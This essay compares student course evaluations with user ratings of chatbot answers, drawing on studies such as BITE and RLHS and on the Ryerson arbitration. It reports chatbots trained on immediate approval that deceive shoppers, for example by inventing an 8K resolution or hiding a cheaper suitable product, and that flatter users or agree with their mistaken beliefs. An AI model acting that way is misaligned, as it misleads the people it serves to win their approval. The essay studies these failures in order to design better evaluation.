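Even with better questions or warnings, people can't know in advance how a course or an answer will turn out. The obvious alternative is to ask them later. In 1980, Overall and Marsh compared end-of-term ratings of 100 courses with ratings by the same students at least a year after graduation. The course averages correlated at .83, so graduates largely kept their earlier opinions.

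This result suggests that students don't often come to appreciate a demanding course later, though teachers sometimes hope they will. But stable ratings aren't necessarily valid. Graduates who never needed the material again have learned little more about how well the teacher taught it, and may only remember whether they liked the course.

Students who have just taken a follow-on course have better evidence about the earlier one. A university could ask physics students, for example, whether calculus had prepared them. But they would know their calculus grades by then, and Cal Poly's committee wants ratings before finals because a grade can leave students grateful or resentful. A narrower question, such as which calculus topics they had to relearn for physics, might reduce the influence of grades while still drawing on their experience in the later course.

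*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces BITE, a browser extension that asks chatbot users about a conversation once around the time it happens and again after a related event. When a conversation concerns a topic such as shopping, travel or job applications, BITE asks the user to rate it on six qualities, including accuracy and trustworthiness. If the user asked for travel advice, for instance, a booking confirmation in their email later triggers questions about whether the conversation influenced the decision and whether they would now rate it differently.

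Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and collected second ratings for 71 of them. Ratings of trust and relevance changed most, and most changes in trust were downward. Participants attributed these changes more to checking other sources or revisiting their options than to the passage of time. This would also explain why graduates' opinions of their courses are so stable, if most graduates had no reason to check.

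The result is tentative because the study had only eight people. The change in trust was barely significant (*p* = 0.045). If the researchers tested all six qualities at the 5% level and the tests were independent, they had a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. BITE also can't confirm that the user followed the advice, and it doesn't ask for feedback when it finds no related event. To use it widely, a company would need permission to monitor people's browsing and email. The extension keeps browsing history on the user's computer unless the user agrees to share it, but many people would probably still refuse.

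### Simulating the outcome

Waiting months for each rating would make training very slow, and letting people act on bad advice to see what happens would be unethical. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose simulating the outcome instead, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

It is meant to fix a specific weakness of immediate ratings. Suppose a chatbot tells a shopper that a television has 8K resolution. The shopper is pleased because they expect a good television, but that expectation came from the chatbot. In simplified form,

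immediate rating ≈ average value of the outcomes the user expects

hindsight rating ≈ average value of the outcomes a world model predicts

A world model is an AI model that predicts what will happen next. Its input doesn't include what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot can raise the hindsight rating only by leading the user to a better choice, not by making false promises.

In the shopping version, the training works like this:

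1. A simulated customer needs a product with a certain feature and would like to pay as little as possible. There are three products to choose from, but the customer can't see their features.
2. The customer asks a chatbot, which can see them.
3. The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
4. The world model reports whether the purchase has the required feature.
5. The customer, now knowing the result, compares this store's service with another store's and picks the better one.
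6. The researchers train the chatbot on thousands of these choices.

For comparison, they trained other chatbots on choices made without step 4. The chatbots were small Llama models from Meta, and a larger Llama model simulated the customer and predicted the outcomes. They built similar setups for recommending restaurants and advising on online courses, and used 10,000 comparisons for training in each of the three.

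Liang and colleagues measured the real benefit to the customer, which they call utility, as follows:

| What the customer does | Utility |
|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Buys a product without the required feature | −1 |
| Buys a product with the feature | Lowest price of any product with the feature ÷ price paid |

If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one has a utility of 1 and buying the other 0.77.

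Under immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. One chatbot ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a utility of −0.71. Because the worst possible utility is −1 and every other result is at least 0, at least 71% of its customers must have bought something that didn't meet their needs. On average, its customers would have been better off leaving the store. In one example, a chatbot trained this way recommended the cheapest television and said it had 8K resolution, though the listing gave no resolution. With hindsight ratings, the same starting model reached a utility of 0.18. The restaurant and course chatbots followed the same pattern.

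The researchers also prove that hindsight improves as the simulation looks further ahead. They add up the value of each future step, multiplying it by a factor *γ* for every step of delay, so that later steps count for less. A simulation that stops after *N* steps can misjudge the difference between two chatbots by at most

*γ*^(*N*+1) × (best value of a step − worst value) / (1 − *γ*)

If *γ* is 0.9 and each step is worth between 0 and 1, stopping after 10 steps can cause an error of up to 3.1, out of a maximum total of 10. Stopping after 50 steps keeps the error below 0.05. The proof assumes that the simulated steps are realistic. For advice whose consequences take years to appear, the simulation would have to be long and accurate.

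### The test with people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online. Each person shopped for an item that had to meet a set requirement, using either a chatbot trained on immediate ratings or one trained with hindsight. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Buyers learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

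| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, so a company that compared only those ratings could not have told which chatbot was misleading its customers. The ratings differed only once buyers found out what they had bought.

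First ratings were significantly correlated with utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings. This fits the idea that training on a rating can make it less valid, because the chatbot learns to please people whether or not it has helped them. A company that has checked its ratings against an outcome should therefore check again after training on them.

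Although the experiment had 200 participants, it tested only 20 sets of replies, all written in advance for ten shopping tasks. Hindsight training still did consistently better across the tasks. The participants also weren't spending their own money, so some may have bought more readily than they would in a real store.

### Where simulated hindsight could fail

All the training ratings came from an AI model. As a check on whether it chose as people would, 30 people judged each of ten training scenarios. The model agreed with the majority on which store was better in all ten, and its purchases and other actions matched people's 95% of the time. But if the true rate of agreement on stores were 80%, the model would still match the majority in all ten scenarios about 11% of the time. The scenarios also didn't test whether vanity affects ratings. A simulated shopper who needs adjustable dishwasher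 racks has no reason to resent the truth about them, while a writer asking about their own novel might.

The tasks were also unusually clear. Each shopper had one requirement, and a table of features showed whether the purchase met it. Someone deciding whether to leave a job has no such table, and the result depends on many later choices. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, complicated chains of events will need a more elaborate simulation.

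Although all the training was about shopping, some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. On a question-answering test of whether models make things up, the original chatbot scored 41%, compared with 38% after training on immediate ratings and 52% after hindsight training. Sycophancy changed much less. On a measure of how far answers shift with the user's preferences, where lower is better, the original scored 0.685, compared with 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after hindsight training.

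The method relies on a world model, but in the shop it still worked with a less accurate one. When the researchers replaced the large world model with the small chatbot's own model, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, which was still far better than −0.71. Their explanation is that the chatbot gains nothing by deceiving users if the outcome doesn't depend on what it told them.

But a chatbot can still learn to give bad advice from a world model's mistakes. If the model overestimates how well people do after quitting their jobs, the chatbot will get high ratings for recommending that they quit. It wouldn't need to deceive anyone, and the simulation would give no sign of a problem. To catch this, a company could follow a random sample of real users and compare what happened to them with what the world model predicted.

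The researchers' own tests showed another failure. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 and said it was the only suitable model, though another suitable one cost $770. The customer then learned that the $950 dishwasher did have adjustable racks, so they had no reason to complain. In a variant that revealed the features of all three products, customers could have spotted the cheaper one.

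People usually see only how their own choice turned out. Someone who takes a job on a chatbot's advice finds out what that job is like, but not how the other offer would have worked out. Graduates can't say how much they would have learned from another teacher. A delayed rating can therefore reveal that advice went badly but still miss that better advice was available. The company can get around this by randomly assigning users to different versions of the chatbot and comparing groups that received different advice.

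### Why return visits are a poor substitute

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring that requires asking users later. A company already has a record of who came back, but it doesn't show whether a returning user knows how the advice turned out, or which of many earlier answers brought them back.

A good answer can make a return visit unnecessary. Suppose that 20% of users whose problem is solved come back that week, compared with 50% of those whose problem isn't. A version that solves 80% of problems will have a return rate of 26%, while one that solves only half will have a return rate of 35%, so the less useful version will look better. A tutor whose students learn to work alone would also score poorly on return visits.

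Continued use also depends on things that have little to do with the quality of the advice. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) studied visitors to compar:IA, a site for comparing AI models. About half continued the conversation after each later answer. When the first answers had taken twice as long as similar ones, the share who continued was about 2.6 percentage points lower. A stricter estimate, based on delays caused by congestion, was smaller and might be zero. Sending another message isn't the same as returning next week, but a company could raise the rate of either by making its chatbot faster, without improving the advice.

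People may also return because they have come to rely on the chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants spent a week asking chatbots for advice. Afterward, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot than a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. People who used a standard chatbot, or one that remembered earlier conversations, became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those whose chatbot was personalized with a survey showed no similar decline. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show what would have happened without one. But if using a chatbot does make people less willing to ask a friend, return visits will rise whether the advice is good or bad.

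A company can learn more from what returning users write than from the fact that they returned. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, sets out rules for identifying people who regret acting on an AI's guidance. The user must say that they acted, not just that they planned to, and must connect the action to the AI. Regret that the user blames on something else doesn't count. A company could search for such statements, and for reports that advice had worked. It would still miss people who left for good or never mentioned the outcome, so it would also need to contact a random sample of everyone who had asked for advice, including those who never came back.

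## Deciding how much the ratings may decide

Even a better form may produce ratings too weak to decide someone's career. Some universities have therefore kept their course evaluations but limited what promotion committees may conclude from them. An AI company can set similar limits, for example by using user ratings to find faults but not to train the model.

### The Ryerson arbitration

Ryerson University in Toronto, now Toronto Metropolitan University, spent 15 years in dispute with its faculty association over course evaluations. Both sides thought students' answers were useful, but the association denied that they measured how well someone taught. In June 2018 the arbitrator, William Kaplan, agreed with the association and ruled that the university must not use the answers to measure teaching effectiveness for promotion or tenure.

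Toronto Metropolitan University's *Arbitration award concerning Faculty Course Survey* (2018) lists the changes. The university would drop the question on whether the teacher was effective overall and replace the numbers on its scale with letters. It would report how many students chose each answer instead of the average, and train committee members to recognize bias. But Kaplan let the evaluations stay in promotion files as evidence of students' experience, such as whether a teacher was available and gave timely feedback. The American Sociological Association therefore overstated the ruling when it wrote in 2019 that the university no longer used student ratings for these decisions.

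According to OCUFA's *Significant arbitration decision on use of student questionnaires for teaching evaluation*, Kaplan relied on reports that Stark and Freishtat wrote for the faculty association and a provincial federation of such associations. He accepted that a teacher's race, gender, accent, age and looks can skew ratings, as can class size and expected grades. AUNBT's *Student Opinion Surveys* (2019), a summary by a New Brunswick faculty association, quotes him calling this evidence "largely uncontested". The ruling is a weak test of the research because Kaplan heard little from scholars who defend the ratings.

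A simulation by Esarey and Valdes suggests how often committees would misjudge teachers. *Why it is wrong to use student evaluations of professors* (Aloyo, 2023) reports that the simulation assumed a correlation of 0.4 between ratings and good teaching, close to Cohen's old estimate. Even so, more than a quarter of the teachers rated in the bottom fifth were better than the median teacher. If both measures follow a bell curve, Texas Tech's correlation of 0.10 would raise that share to about 44%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

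Aloyo concludes that having no measure is better than having a flawed one. That depends on what committees use instead, since a dean's general impression of a teacher can be biased too.

The consultant Alex Usher thought the ruling still allowed universities to adjust ratings, for instance by adding half a point to women's scores. Michela (2018), in *Feedback on Feedback Questionnaires’ Use and Misuse*, replies that bias varies too much for this to work. At the University of Waterloo, students with low marks rated women below men, but students with high marks did not. A fixed bonus would therefore give too much to a woman with strong students and too little to one with weak students. This is a good reason not to add the same amount to every woman's score, but Michela goes too far in calling a helpful adjustment impossible, since the Girona researchers reduced the unfairness caused by harsh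 raters.

### Limits elsewhere, and a law that requires more weight

In a 2019 statement endorsed by more than 20 other scholarly societies, the American Sociological Association recommended that universities ask students about their experiences, combine the answers with other evidence, and train the people who interpret them. It also recommended that any report of scores include the distribution and response rate. Under the statement, universities should not compare teachers' scores with one another or with a department average, but they may look for patterns in one teacher's ratings over time.

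Comparing each teacher's ratings only with their own past ratings removes biases that stay constant, such as a penalty for an accent. But a teacher who starts grading more leniently will still seem to improve, so the incentive to inflate grades remains.

By contrast, since June 2025 the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 3345.452* (2025) has required state institutions to base at least 25% of the teaching part of a full-time professor's annual review on student evaluations. The code's *Section 3345.451* (2025) requires those evaluations to focus on teaching effectiveness and student learning, the use that Kaplan prohibited at Ryerson.

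Student ratings that count for 25% of a total score can still account for most of the variation in that total. Suppose student ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, while colleagues give nearly everyone a similar score, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After weighting at 25% and 75%, the standard deviations are 0.125 for the student ratings and 0.075 for the colleagues' scores. If the two are unrelated, student ratings account for 74% of the variance in the total. Committees may also rely on the ratings whatever the policy is. Brad Wuetherick, who directed a teaching center at Dalhousie University, says in University Affairs' *Do universities put too much weight on student evaluations of teaching?* that ratings get used on their own "because it's a number".

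### Whether colleagues judge teaching better

The usual additions are classroom observation by colleagues and a teaching portfolio (or dossier), in which teachers collect their course materials and reflect on their work. Kaplan thought that together these gave the most accurate picture of someone's teaching, but the evidence for that is thin.

Classroom observers often disagree. Ganimian, Ho and Campos Quintero (2026), in *The Reliability of Classroom Observations and Student Surveys in Non-Research Settings*, collected 45 estimates from earlier studies of schoolteachers. The median reliability of a single observation was 0.38, so only 38% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between teachers. In one large American study, it took four lessons, each scored by a different person, to reach a reliability of about 0.65.

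Student ratings are more consistent because there are more raters. If one rating has reliability *r*, the average of *n* ratings has

reliability = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ganimian and colleagues cite an American estimate of 0.16 for the reliability of one student's rating. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average rating from a class of 30 would have a reliability of 0.85, far higher than that of a single visit by a colleague. But the formula counts any bias the students share as agreement, so high reliability doesn't make the ratings valid.

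In *Colleagues as Raters of Classroom Instruction* (1974), Centra had three colleagues visit each of 54 university teachers twice. The colleagues rated the teachers more generously than students did and agreed little with one another, though each colleague's two ratings of a teacher were fairly similar. Centra thought such ratings too unreliable for tenure decisions without much more training or many more visits. In AAUP's *Student Evaluations of Teaching are Not Valid*, John Lawrence, a former department chair who opposes relying on student ratings, describes a similar impression from reading hundreds of colleagues' reports.

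However, at one business school, colleagues' annual observations correlated positively with measures of student learning and tracked them better than student ratings did. But observers can share students' biases. In Chicago, principals and their assistants also gave teachers higher ratings in years when those teachers had easier classes.

Portfolios have a different weakness, because teachers choose what to include. In *Arbitration decision on student evaluations of teaching applauded by faculty* (Farr, 2018), a faculty representative says that portfolios and peer evaluation have been shown to be more reliable than student ratings. The article names no studies, and a reader, Jim Clark, asked for them in the comments. Centra did think that colleagues might be able to judge course outlines and exams reliably. Aloyo suggests checking a syllabus for quizzes spread over the term, which help students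 remember. This check measures a teacher's methods, not the results, but the teacher's charm can't affect it.

The better argument for combining sources is that students and colleagues miss different things. A colleague can tell whether a lecture on tax law was accurate, while students know whether the teacher answered their emails.

### Keeping what students know

Clark also objected that a few visits can't replace the judgment of people who attended all term. Cal Poly's committee makes the related point in *Student Perceptions of Learning Experience (SPLE)* that only students can report whether they felt comfortable participating or could see how the course fit together. Ryerson kept its evaluations, whereas a university that abolished them would lose this information.

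Michela suggests using very low ratings as an early warning. Someone with no say over pay, such as an associate chair for undergraduate teaching, would receive them and ask the teacher what had happened. The teacher might need help, or might have taught an unpopular required course at 8 a.m. Because nobody loses a raise over the rating, a false alarm leads to little more than a conversation.

### Four ways to use ratings of AI answers

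The equivalent for a chatbot is to look for faults in low-rated conversations, which puts the least optimization pressure on the ratings. Suppose 10% of all conversations contain a serious fault, but 40% of those with a thumbs-down do. A reviewer who reads 500 conversations with a thumbs-down would find about 200 with serious faults, compared with about 50 in a random sample of 500. The ratings don't have to be very valid, because a person checks each case before anyone changes the model.

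This method misses faults that please users, such as telling them a failed booking succeeded, so the team should also read a random sample of conversations. If a kind of fault appears in that sample but rarely among the thumbs-down conversations, the ratings are missing it.

Using ratings to compare finished models gives the ratings more influence. Han and colleagues suggest blocking the release of any model that their reward model predicts will earn fewer hearts, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. This takes little effort and can catch a version that users will dislike. But a model that flatters less or refuses dangerous requests more often may also earn fewer hearts, so a predicted drop should lead someone to investigate rather than trigger an automatic block, which could stop an improvement.

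Choosing once between two versions adds little pressure, but the pressure builds with repeated choices. Ten choices in a row, each between new variants of the last winner, could raise ratings about three times as much as a single choice of the best of 16. A team should worry if the winners keep getting warmer or more agreeable, or if its testers dislike a version that users rate highly. In April 2025, OpenAI sided with its users over its testers. It has since promised to block launches over such concerns even when A/B tests look good.

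The other two uses put ratings into training, either with limits or by adding them freely to the other rewards.

### Why a condition differs from a weight

Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan that contains a serious arithmetic error. Answer A points out the error, and answer B praises the plan. One reward model scores quality and another predicts approval. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

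reward = quality + *w* × approval

The company could also cap how much approval counts, or count it only when quality reaches a minimum:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.8 | 0.5 | |
| Approval | 0.3 | 0.9 | |
| Weighted sum, *w* = 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.77 | A |
| Weighted sum, *w* = 1 | 1.10 | 1.40 | B |
| *w* = 1, approval capped at 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.00 | A |
| *w* = 1, approval counts only if quality is at least 0.7 | 1.10 | 0.50 | A |

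In a weighted sum, enough approval can make up for any loss of quality. Here B wins whenever *w* is above 0.5. Even at 0.3, B would win if training raised its approval score above 1.3, which is possible because many reward models have no maximum score. With the condition, B gets no credit for approval, however high, so A wins at any weight.

Above the minimum, the conditional reward is a weighted sum again. An answer with quality 0.71 and approval 0.9 would get 1.61, more than the 1.45 for an answer with quality 0.95 and approval 0.5. Adding the cap reverses the order, because the first answer's reward falls to 1.21 while the second's stays at 1.45. The condition also fails if the quality model misses the error in the plan and scores B at 0.72.

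A limited reward therefore suits a company that wants a pleasant chatbot and has a quality score it trusts. Two warning signs are answers clustering just above the minimum and a rise in the quality score that human checkers can't confirm. The method also takes more computation, because every answer needs both a hearts score and a helpfulness score. Meta scored the two on separate prompts, and its helpfulness model was nearly nine times the size of its hearts model.

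Adding ratings freely is simpler and makes sense when approval is most of what the company wants, as with a pirate character people chat with for fun. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights effectively limited the damage. They also found that predicted hearts tended to rise with helpfulness but fall with safety, so a larger weight on hearts may make the model less safe.

As with Ohio's 25%, the weight alone doesn't show how much the ratings matter. If four candidate answers have nearly the same quality score, even a small weight on approval will decide which one wins. The clearest warning sign is that ratings rise while scores on separate tests of quality fall. Another warning sign is an odd new habit, even one that looks harmless, like the extra goodbyes from Meta's chatbot when hearts had a weight of only 0.1.

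### Whether thumbs-down is safer than thumbs-up

OpenAI has written that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". Low ratings may also be more informative than high ones in education, since ratings in the business courses Stroebe describes identified the weakest teachers but not the best. Training a chatbot only to avoid complaints also wouldn't reward it for becoming more charming once users had stopped complaining.

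But users also complain about answers they need. If 50 in 1,000 users with a mistaken belief give a thumbs-down when the chatbot corrects them, but only 10 in 1,000 do when it agrees with them, penalizing thumbs-down would train the chatbot to agree. Penalizing thumbs-down can have a different effect from rewarding thumbs-up only because most users press neither button. If every user had to press one, each additional thumbs-up would mean one fewer thumbs-down.

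The evidence from companies doesn't show whether thumbs-down is safer to train on than thumbs-up. OpenAI's failed update used both, so we can't tell which did more harm. At Meta, the link between thumbs-down and users leaving was slightly stronger than the link between thumbs-up and users staying, but neither link shows whether the answers helped. A company could find out by training two otherwise identical versions of a model, one on each signal, and testing both for sycophancy and accuracy. Until then, thumbs-down looks like the better guide to which conversations to read, but there is little reason to assume that training on it is safer.

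### Questions for judging another team's use of ratings

1. Did the team compare the ratings with a separately measured outcome? It should have done so across many versions of the model, and again after training on the ratings. Return visits and predicted ratings don't count as outcomes.
2. Did it test what else raises the ratings? Look for experiments that change only tone, length or agreement, and that include wrong answers.
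3. Whose ratings are missing? The team should know what share of users and conversations its ratings cover, and should have asked a random sample of users as a check.
4. How much do the ratings really decide? Ask how often the chosen answer or model would have been different without them, and what happened at lower weights.
5. Who can stop a launch that users like? That person needs evidence that doesn't depend on users' approval, and should not be responsible for raising ratings or return visits. Ask for a case in which they said no and the launch did not go ahead.
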